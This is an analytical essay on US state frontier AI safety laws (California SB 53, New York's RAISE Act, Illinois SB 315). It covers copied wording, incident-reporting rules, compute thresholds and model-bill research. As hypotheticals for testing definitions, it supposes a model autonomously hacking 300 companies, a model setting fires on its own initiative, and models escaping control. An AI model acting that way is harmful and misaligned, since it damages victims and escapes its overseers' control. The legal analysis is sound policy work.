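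### What drafters copied word for word

By this measure, the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in the three state laws match almost perfectly. The match is closer than Davis Wright Tremaine suggests when it says the Illinois law "closely tracks" the definitions in California and New York. The exceptions are also the same, including one for harm from other software when the model "did not materially contribute" to that harm.

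New York's June bill copied from SB 1047 instead. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary, lists the bill's four kinds of incident that raise the risk of critical harm. SB 1047 has the same four in the same order and in nearly the same words. New York broadened the last one, unauthorised use of a model. SB 1047 counted such use only if its purpose or result was critical harm, while New York counted any unauthorised use that was evidence of an increased risk.

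New York repealed this list when it replaced the June text with California's. The repeal removed most of the SB 1047 wording that had been enacted in either of these definitions. One phrase in SB 1047's list, "inadvertent release", still appears in the 2026 Utah and Nebraska bills.

Some of the most obvious copying is in the bills' findings, which explain why a legislature is acting and impose no duties. Illinois House Bill 3506 opens with findings that repeat SB 1047's and replace "Californians" with "Illinoisans". It also adapts SB 1047's list of AI's benefits, which mentions medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, by removing wildfire forecasting and adding education. Because findings impose no duties, a comparison of whole bills can exaggerate how much of the law is the same.

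### What drafters copied with new numbers

The duty to report incidents is a better example of selective copying. California, New York and Illinois all require a report of any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but each names its own office to receive the report. New York and Illinois also changed the deadline and when it starts to run. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, while New York's runs from either a determination that the incident has happened or "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has.

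Illinois kept only the second of New York's two starting points. The difference is small, because a developer that has determined an incident happened must already have had good reason to believe it. The FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House uses the same test as Illinois. All three texts share a run of 14 words here, which is too long and specific to be a coincidence.

The Illinois reporting section also appears to combine two sources, because it lists the contents of a report twice. The first list matches the four items in California's law. The second, a few lines later, omits the fourth item, whether the incident involved internal use. According to Hunton, New York's June bill had the same three-item list. New York's amended law has only the four-item list. The Illinois drafters may have worked partly from New York's abandoned June bill, though they could also have shortened California's list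 themselves.

The match between New York's June bill and SB 53 could also mean that some of California's wording came from New York, unless both states took it from an earlier draft. The New York legislature passed its three-item list in June 2025, a month before Wiener added incident reporting to SB 53.

The three states' 24-hour rules for imminent danger are worded almost identically and let the developer alert whichever authority is appropriate to the incident. The two federal texts copy the deadline but name only law enforcement agencies. A developer that learned of an imminent pathogen release could alert a public health agency under the state rules, if that was the appropriate authority, but would have to alert a law enforcement agency under either federal text.

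### What the bills share only as an idea

SB 53 took its general approach to severe harm from SB 1047 but rewrote most of the language. Both bills cover mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and crimes committed by a model, and both exclude information that is available elsewhere. But SB 1047 covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, while SB 53 lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft. A model that set fires on its own initiative would fit SB 1047's description, but the developer could argue that SB 53 does not list arson. The fires might still count under SB 53 if the deaths they caused amounted to murder or if the model had escaped control.

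The Great American AI Act draft made a similar change to the state laws' wording on weapons, replacing "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". Simple but secret advice could count under the federal wording even if it was below expert level. The draft also dropped the states' general exceptions for public information and for harm from other software, and the FRONTIER Act restored them in almost the same words.

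SB 1047's drafters therefore had more influence on what the later laws cover than on the wording of these definitions. The wording that spread came from SB 53. Its drafters are hard to identify, so a high similarity score in New York or Illinois shows that the text came from California but not which group, company or official wrote it.

### How five words change which events count

Suppose a frontier model, acting with no meaningful human oversight, breaks into 300 companies over six months and causes $5 million of damage at each. Nobody is hurt. The total damage is $1.5 billion, but each break-in causes far less than $1 billion.

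SB 53 counts only damage "arising from a single incident", and neither it nor the laws copied from it define an incident. The developer could argue that there were 300 separate incidents, each far too small to count. The state could reply that one model carried out one campaign. If the developer won, the harm would not count as coming from a catastrophic risk, and the developer might not have to report any of it. The other grounds for a report would be hard to use, because they require an injury or a deception that materially increases catastrophic risk.

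The total would have counted under SB 1047, which had no single-incident condition, set a damage figure half as high, and mentioned a "series of cyberattacks" in its item on critical infrastructure. It would also have counted under New York's June bill, which set the figure at $1 billion but didn't require the damage to come from one incident.

The Great American AI Act draft left out the five words, so a large developer's framework would have had to cover the risk of such a campaign. The FRONTIER Act put the words back seven weeks later. Under that bill, a developer could argue that its framework need not cover the risk, though it might still have to report the campaign as a loss of control, which requires no minimum amount of damage.

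A similarity score would barely reflect the removal of "arising from a single incident" from SB 53's definition. The definition's opening, up to the list of harms, is 60 words long, and without that phrase it would still score about 85 percent against the original.

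## What drafting in advance gains and loses

Legislatures often notice a new danger suddenly, after a scandal or a striking new product, and many meet for only part of the year. An advocacy group that has already written a bill can hand it over while lawmakers are still interested. But drafting in advance also lets outsiders choose what a legislature debates, and it can spread an early mistake or an outdated number to several states at once. Much of the evidence on both points comes from other subjects, because states have considered only about a dozen prominent frontier AI bills.

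### How often copied bills become law

In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of copied bills. The newspapers' software compared nearly a million bills from the states and Congress with known model bills. The investigation found that lawmakers had introduced at least 10,000 near-copies in eight years and that more than 2,100 had become law. The software matched identical wording, so it missed bills with borrowed ideas in new wording.

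In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin started with nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group and used a method that could recognise shared concepts as well as shared wording. They estimated that legislators derived 10,370 bills from these proposals between 1995 and 2013, and that 1,573 of the bills became law.

These counts imply success rates of about 21 and 15 percent. About a quarter of the frontier AI bills, three of roughly a dozen, have become law. The similarity between these rates means little, because one more law would raise the AI rate by about eight points. The rates also don't show that copying helps, because they come without a rate for similar bills that lawmakers wrote themselves.

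An internal ALEC document credited the group's model bills with 231 new state laws in 1995. To explain ALEC's success, Hertel-Fernandez compared the number of these laws in each of 49 states with a survey of legislators and with measures of the state's politics and resources. The statistical model predicted 14 ALEC laws where legislators spent the least time on policy and about two where they spent the most. It predicted eight in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal.

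Legislative resources mattered much more in conservative states. In the most conservative state, the model predicted a gap of eleven laws between the best- and worst-equipped legislature. In the most liberal state, the gap was only three, which could be due to chance. California and New York ranked near the bottom for ALEC laws, although their lawmakers had introduced 41 and 37 of the group's bills. A shortage of staff seems to have made lawmakers rely on a group they already agreed with. The study did not test whether understaffed liberal legislatures rely on liberal groups in the same way.

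Garrett and Jansa (2015), in *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, asked whether states copy from interest groups or from each other. They linked state laws on insurance coverage for abortion and the use of force in self-defence to the texts they most resembled. On both subjects, an interest group's model bill was the most central text in the resulting network. Their research summary, *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, gives the example of Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law, which scored 0.948 out of 1 for similarity to ALEC's model.

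Their measure, cosine similarity, compares how often each word appears in two texts and ignores the order of the words:

similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

A · B multiplies the two texts' counts for each word and adds up the results, while |A| is the square root of the sum of A's squared counts. Suppose one text uses "developer" twice and "auditor" once, and another uses "developer" once and "auditor" twice. The score is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) ÷ (√5 × √5), or 0.8, even if the two texts set opposite rules. So when two laws cover the same subject, a moderately high score is weak evidence that one copied the other. The evidence of copying in Oklahoma is much stronger, because whole passages also match ALEC's word for word.

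Garrett and Jansa chose two subjects on which a group had promoted a model bill, so their result cannot show how common such copying is. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2022) is broader, comparing more than 1,000 model bills with more than 2,400 state bills that challenged national policies. It found that lawmakers wrote their own bills or borrowed from other states more often than they used a model bill.

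Frontier AI legislation fits the 2022 finding better. New York and Illinois mostly copied California's statute, SB 53, rather than a draft from an advocacy group's website. The groups that sponsored SB 53 influenced those states through a text that California's committees, AI companies and governor had already changed.

### Speed and its price

Later bills passed faster than earlier ones, as expected if a prepared text saves time. Times in the table run from the first version of each bill that had duties for frontier developers. New York's time starts with the Senate version.

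| Bill | First full text | Time to pass both houses | Time to signature or veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | February 7, 2024 | 204 days | 235 days (vetoed) |
| RAISE Act | March 27, 2025 | 77 days | 267 days |
| SB 53 | July 8, 2025 | 67 days | 83 days |
| Illinois SB 315 | May 11, 2026 | 16 days | 56 days |

Illinois lawmakers could take their definitions from two enacted laws, which left them less to negotiate. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic and the approaching end of the session may also have helped the bill pass quickly. A ready text does little to speed up signing when the governor wants a different one. New York's legislature also acted quickly, but the governor took six months to sign the bill and another three to finish the rewrite.

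According to the 2019 investigation, the most successful copied bill in any field was Right to Try, which lets dying patients ask for experimental drugs. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative group in Arizona, promoted the bill in as many states as possible to pressure Congress. It passed in 41 states within about four years, and a federal version followed in 2018. OpenAI's "reverse federalism" is a similar strategy.

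Although Right to Try spread quickly, it seems to have changed little. The Food and Drug Administration already let about 1,000 patients a year use experimental drugs and approved more than 90 percent of requests. When the newspapers asked who had used the new law, the Goldwater Institute could point to two patients and a Texas doctor who had run a trial with 200.

A group also has to survive long enough to offer its draft at the right time. The Center for AI Policy ran out of money a year before the Trump administration restricted two of Anthropic's models, and nobody appears to have revived its licensing drafts.

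Fast passage leaves less time for people to read a bill. The Illinois House voted eight days after the final wording appeared. Supporters could fairly reply that most of this wording had been public in California for eight months. The yearly audit was the main new part, and it needed the most scrutiny.

### Help for small legislatures

In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) studied nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. They estimated which states would adopt a policy, then how much each adopter would copy from the most similar earlier law. They predicted that California, whose legislature has the most resources, would score about 21 points lower on a 100-point copying scale than New Hampshire, whose legislature has the fewest. Spending on staff seemed to matter most, but that result was no longer statistically significant under a method with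 looser assumptions.

New York does not fit this pattern. Its well-staffed legislature wrote and passed its own bill. The copying began when Governor Hochul sent back California's text with ten days left to negotiate, so a shortage of time can apparently lead even a large government to copy.

Legislatures with fewer resources have gained little from prepared AI bills so far. Lawmakers in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee introduced bills that probably came from a shared template, and none became law. The template may have saved them months of drafting, but it could not overcome opposition from the White House or stop a committee from replacing the text.

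Besides supplying draft bills, ALEC pays for meetings, answers lawmakers' research requests and introduces new legislators to each other. Hertel-Fernandez said in the 2019 investigation that progressive groups had not matched conservatives' success because they had not invested in such relationships. The Center for AI Policy, with at most ten full-time employees, had the same weakness. The Secure AI Project has sent staff to speak for bills in several states, which is closer to ALEC's approach.

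### Tested wording, uniform rules and a second chance

Lawmakers have good reason to copy wording that courts have approved. Hinkle (2015) found that when a federal appeals court struck down a state law, the chance that another state would adopt it fell by as much as 28 percent. When a court upheld a law, states copied more of its text.

No court appears to have interpreted the frontier AI definitions yet. Lawmakers who copy California's text know that companies and a governor have accepted it, which helps them pass a bill but does not show that the wording works. The best practical test so far was the Hugging Face breach, and California officials concluded that their law did not require a report.

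Uniform duties are a clearer gain. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in *The State of State AI Law* (2025) that very different state laws could create the patchwork that supporters of a federal moratorium feared, while similar laws could lead to broader standards. Since then, three states have adopted nearly the same rules, so a developer can use one safety framework for all three.

Large developers benefit most. Engine, a group that represents startups, warns in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that the shared template also affects smaller companies that build on the largest models. The three laws place no duties on a startup that only uses another company's model, so the effect would be indirect, for example through higher prices. Engine's broader complaint about the patchwork of state laws is more convincing, because lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills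 in the 2026 sessions and a common frontier law does nothing to reconcile the rest.

Engine reports that a fourth state, Connecticut, also regulates frontier developers through SB 5, a 2026 law mainly about other uses of AI. However, Engine does not count Connecticut among the states with laws aimed at catastrophic risk.

A bill can also be useful after it fails. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2015) traced wording through bills in Congress and found that laws often draw on several failed drafts. SB 1047 influenced SB 53 mainly through its structure, since SB 53 kept little of its wording on severe harm and incidents. The veto also gave Wiener a detailed record of objections, most of which the next bill could avoid.

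Trying again is harder to justify when the public has rejected the idea. In 2018 Arizona voters turned down a law offering private school vouchers to all students, 65 percent to 35. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the groups behind the policy announced within hours that they would keep supplying proposals, and new voucher bills soon followed. SB 1047's supporters had a better case for trying again, because both houses had passed their bill.

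### Outside authors and their funders

The 2019 investigation found that the origins of model bills are often hidden. The newspapers interviewed more than 50 lawmakers who had sponsored copied bills. Half knew they had used model legislation, but 20 did not know where their bill came from or said they had written at least part of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania state representative, was stunned to learn that he had put his name to 72 copied bills.

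A bill's title can also mislead. ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act made it harder for people with asbestos-related cancer to sue companies. Mark Behrens, who co-chaired ALEC's civil justice task force, testified for the bill in at least 13 states. Lawmakers in several of those states did not learn that he belonged to ALEC.

California's frontier AI bills were more open, since committee analyses named the sponsors. In Nebraska and Tennessee, people from the Secure AI Project also spoke under the group's name. But nobody has publicly identified the author of the template those states probably used, and Wiener's office could not say who had made the late edits to SB 53. Sponsors could answer much of this criticism by publishing each draft they give a legislator, with its date and their main funders.

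CSIS notes that some of the civil society groups working on both the European code of practice and the American state bills had the same philanthropic funders. Several organisations on a list of supporters may therefore depend on fewer donors than a legislator would assume. Shared funding does not make their arguments wrong, but it weakens the impression that they reached the same view independently.

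The comparison with ALEC also has limits. Hertel-Fernandez reports that ALEC's corporate members paid between $7,000 and $25,000 a year, while legislators paid $50. ALEC promised companies in one newsletter that "nowhere else can you get a return that high". Donors to AI safety groups usually have no comparable profit to gain from a bill, but there are exceptions. Dan Hendrycks held a stake in an AI security company while promoting SB 1047, and an investor in Anthropic pledged millions to help elect Alex Bores. Anthropic has also backed rules that it mostly follows already. Critics are right to ask who pays, but they should apply the same scrutiny to the companies and investors opposing these bills.

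Companies can also use questions about authorship to wear down a small group. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode for "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Answering a subpoena takes time and legal help, which a company can spare more easily than an advocacy group can.

Defenders of model bills consider outside drafting normal. "This is how all laws are written," Allison Anderman, a lawyer at a gun control group, told the 2019 investigation. One poll also suggests that the sponsors of SB 1047 had not imposed an unpopular idea. Astral Codex Ten reports that Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. People may answer differently, though, when they know who wrote a bill.

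### Copied errors and poor local fit

Some copying errors are merely embarrassing. The American Prospect (2012) reported that a Florida legislator, Rachel Burgin, filed a measure on corporate taxes that began with ALEC's mission statement. Hansen and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which Missouri's governor vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal law, a mistake lawmakers had copied from an ALEC model.

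Indiana lawmakers combined borrowed provisions in a religious freedom law. Together, the provisions let businesses discriminate against gay and transgender people, and lawmakers soon had to amend the law. Someone who checked each provision separately could easily have missed this effect.

Frontier AI bills have errors of both kinds. The faulty definition of child safety risks in Illinois's SB 3261 appears to be left over from a text like Utah's, but the bill stalled before the error could do any harm. California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident was a deliberate compromise, and it is now law in three states.

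One counterargument to the concern that shared drafts spread mistakes is that states can share corrections just as easily. The Hugging Face breach exposed the same gap in every copy, and drafters can already take broader wording from Utah's bill and the two federal texts. But each legislature still has to pass an amendment, and companies that accepted the narrow definition may resist a wider one.

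Lawmakers also learn less when states adopt identical rules. Garrett and Jansa question whether states that copy an interest group's text are still experimenting with policy. If three states define an incident the same way, nobody can compare the results of different definitions. The frontier AI laws do allow some comparison. California allows 15 days for most reports, New York allows 72 hours, and only Illinois requires an audit.

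A bill that fits local conditions poorly is less of a problem for AI than for schools or welfare, because a developer sells the same model everywhere. Fit matters more when the bill relies on existing state law. Copying California's whistleblower clause would have added little in New York except an anonymous reporting channel, because New York's general whistleblower law was already broader. The copied clause might also have led to disputes over which law applied.

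### Time to organise, and a ceiling on later bills

A published draft gives opponents something specific to attack. SB 1047 was before the legislature for almost seven months, long enough for startups, investors and members of Congress to join the trade groups that had opposed it from the start. According to The New Republic, eight members of Congress from California signed a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. Wiener said this was the only time members of Congress had lobbied against one of his state bills.

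An unsponsored draft can also create problems for someone else's bill. Neil Chilson's article in Reason attacked the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft act and SB 1047 together, as products of effective altruism. There is no evidence that SB 1047 lost any votes because of the article, but its sponsors had to respond to criticism of effective altruism as well as of the bill itself.

Public criticism also improves bills, as it did with SB 1047's shutdown rule. Keeping a draft private until the last week prevents these corrections as well as the attacks.

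It is harder to say whether a compromise limits how strict later laws can be. Hochul used California's law to replace a stronger bill in New York, which is good evidence that it can. But Illinois then added an audit, and Newsom's administration has since proposed going much further. Each state's additions have survived where large developers accepted them. Bans on releasing dangerous models have not survived anywhere, but SB 1047 failed before there was a California law to copy, so the limit may depend more on what companies will tolerate than on the text of the compromise.

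### Does 10^26 still pick out the right models?

The threshold of 10^26 operations dates from October 2023, and Illinois still used it in a 2026 law. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first known model to pass it was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolated past trends and expected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with 10 in its lower scenario and 80 in its higher one. It expected more than 200 by 2030.

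*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) similarly estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

A fixed number falls behind quickly at the rate of growth Epoch AI assumed, in which the largest training run grows 4.6 times each year. Its estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Two years later, in February 2027, the largest run would use:

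4.6 × 10^26 × 4.6 × 4.6 ≈ 10^28 operations

That is about a hundred times the threshold, which no model had crossed in 2023. The threshold would then also cover models well behind the leading ones.

The public count has grown much more slowly than forecast. CSIS found only three models above the threshold in May 2026, and that number is uncertain. Epoch AI, whose list mostly covers models up to mid-2025, puts one of the three, GPT-4.5, below the threshold, at 6.4 × 10^25. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above the threshold, at 1.5 × 10^26, but labels that figure speculative, and it gives no figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

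When developers publish too little information, Epoch AI often estimates computation from a model's test scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to move either GPT-4.5 or Claude Opus 4 across the threshold. The low count could mean that developers are getting better results from smaller training runs, or that they have stopped publishing what outsiders need for an estimate. Developers know their own totals, so they can still apply the law, but outside groups cannot easily check whether a company has left out a model.

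Covering too many models does limited harm for now, because the heavier duties apply only to large companies, as defined by revenue. Covering thirty models instead of three would mean more reports, but not ten times as many companies with those duties. As computation gets cheaper, more universities and startups could cross the computing threshold, but they would have only the lighter duties.

Failing to cover a dangerous model is worse than covering a routine one. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2024 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2026. It would be just as dangerous, but the laws would no longer cover it. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that critics of SB 1047 had predicted the threshold would cover routine models and miss dangerous ones.

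Lawmakers have found it hard to write a better test. New York's June 2025 bill covered some distilled models, but CSIS points out that such a clause would miss small, powerful models made in other ways. CSIS prefers the European approach of letting an official body designate models below the threshold. California dropped a weaker version of that idea, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

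For now, the threshold and the revenue cutoff together cover the companies that most people would expect a frontier AI law to cover, but they are a poor guide to which models are dangerous, especially small ones. Any number in a law can become outdated, and copying makes the problem worse because each new state enacts the old number without checking whether it is still right. Drafters could make the number expire after two or three years, which would force the legislature to review it.

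### Sponsors and ambition in the AI cases

The table sorts the main texts by whether a legislator was committed to them at the start and by how much they required of developers.

| | With a committed legislator | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Could block a release or add liability for severe harm | SB 1047: vetoed; New York's June 2025 bill: replaced soon after signing; Illinois SB 3261: stalled | Center for AI Policy's 2024 and 2025 acts: no sponsor found |
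| Mainly publication, reporting or audits | SB 53, New York's final law and Illinois SB 315: enacted; Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills: failed; Michigan and Massachusetts bills: not enacted | Dean Ball's bill: no sponsor found; Anthropic's outline: similar elements in SB 53 |

None of the four drafts without a legislative sponsor appears to have reached a legislature as written. A committed sponsor seems necessary, but comparing these drafts with sponsored ones exaggerates the sponsor's effect. Legislators choose drafts they think can pass, so a draft may lack a sponsor because it was unpromising to begin with. The Center for AI Policy and Ball also wrote for Congress, which has passed no frontier AI law.

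Modest bills did better than ambitious ones. CSIS agrees, and adds that the successful laws mostly mirror what the industry already does. Engine describes a similar shift to narrower bills in another part of AI policy. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one before the first took effect, and Connecticut passed a narrower bill after two broader attempts had failed. Still, modest bills failed in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee.

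An ambitious bill could also make a later one look moderate. Astral Codex Ten reports that after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, some supporters warned that the industry had rejected the best deal it would ever get and that the next bill would be harsher. The next bill, SB 53, was milder, and Anthropic endorsed it. Perhaps the fight over SB 1047 made companies more willing to accept SB 53, or perhaps they would have accepted a transparency law in 2024. One such sequence in California isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

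Too much else changed between the veto and the Illinois law to isolate the effect of drafting in advance. OpenAI went from opposing state bills to supporting one with mandatory audits. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and CSIS says the White House became noticeably more concerned about frontier AI afterwards. Lobbying also varied from state to state, and the White House reportedly treated similar bills in Utah and Tennessee very differently.

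California may soon provide a more useful comparison. If a legislator introduces the standards and shutdown powers that Newsom's administration proposed in November 2026, the state will again consider an ambitious bill, this time after a major breach and with a transparency law already in force.
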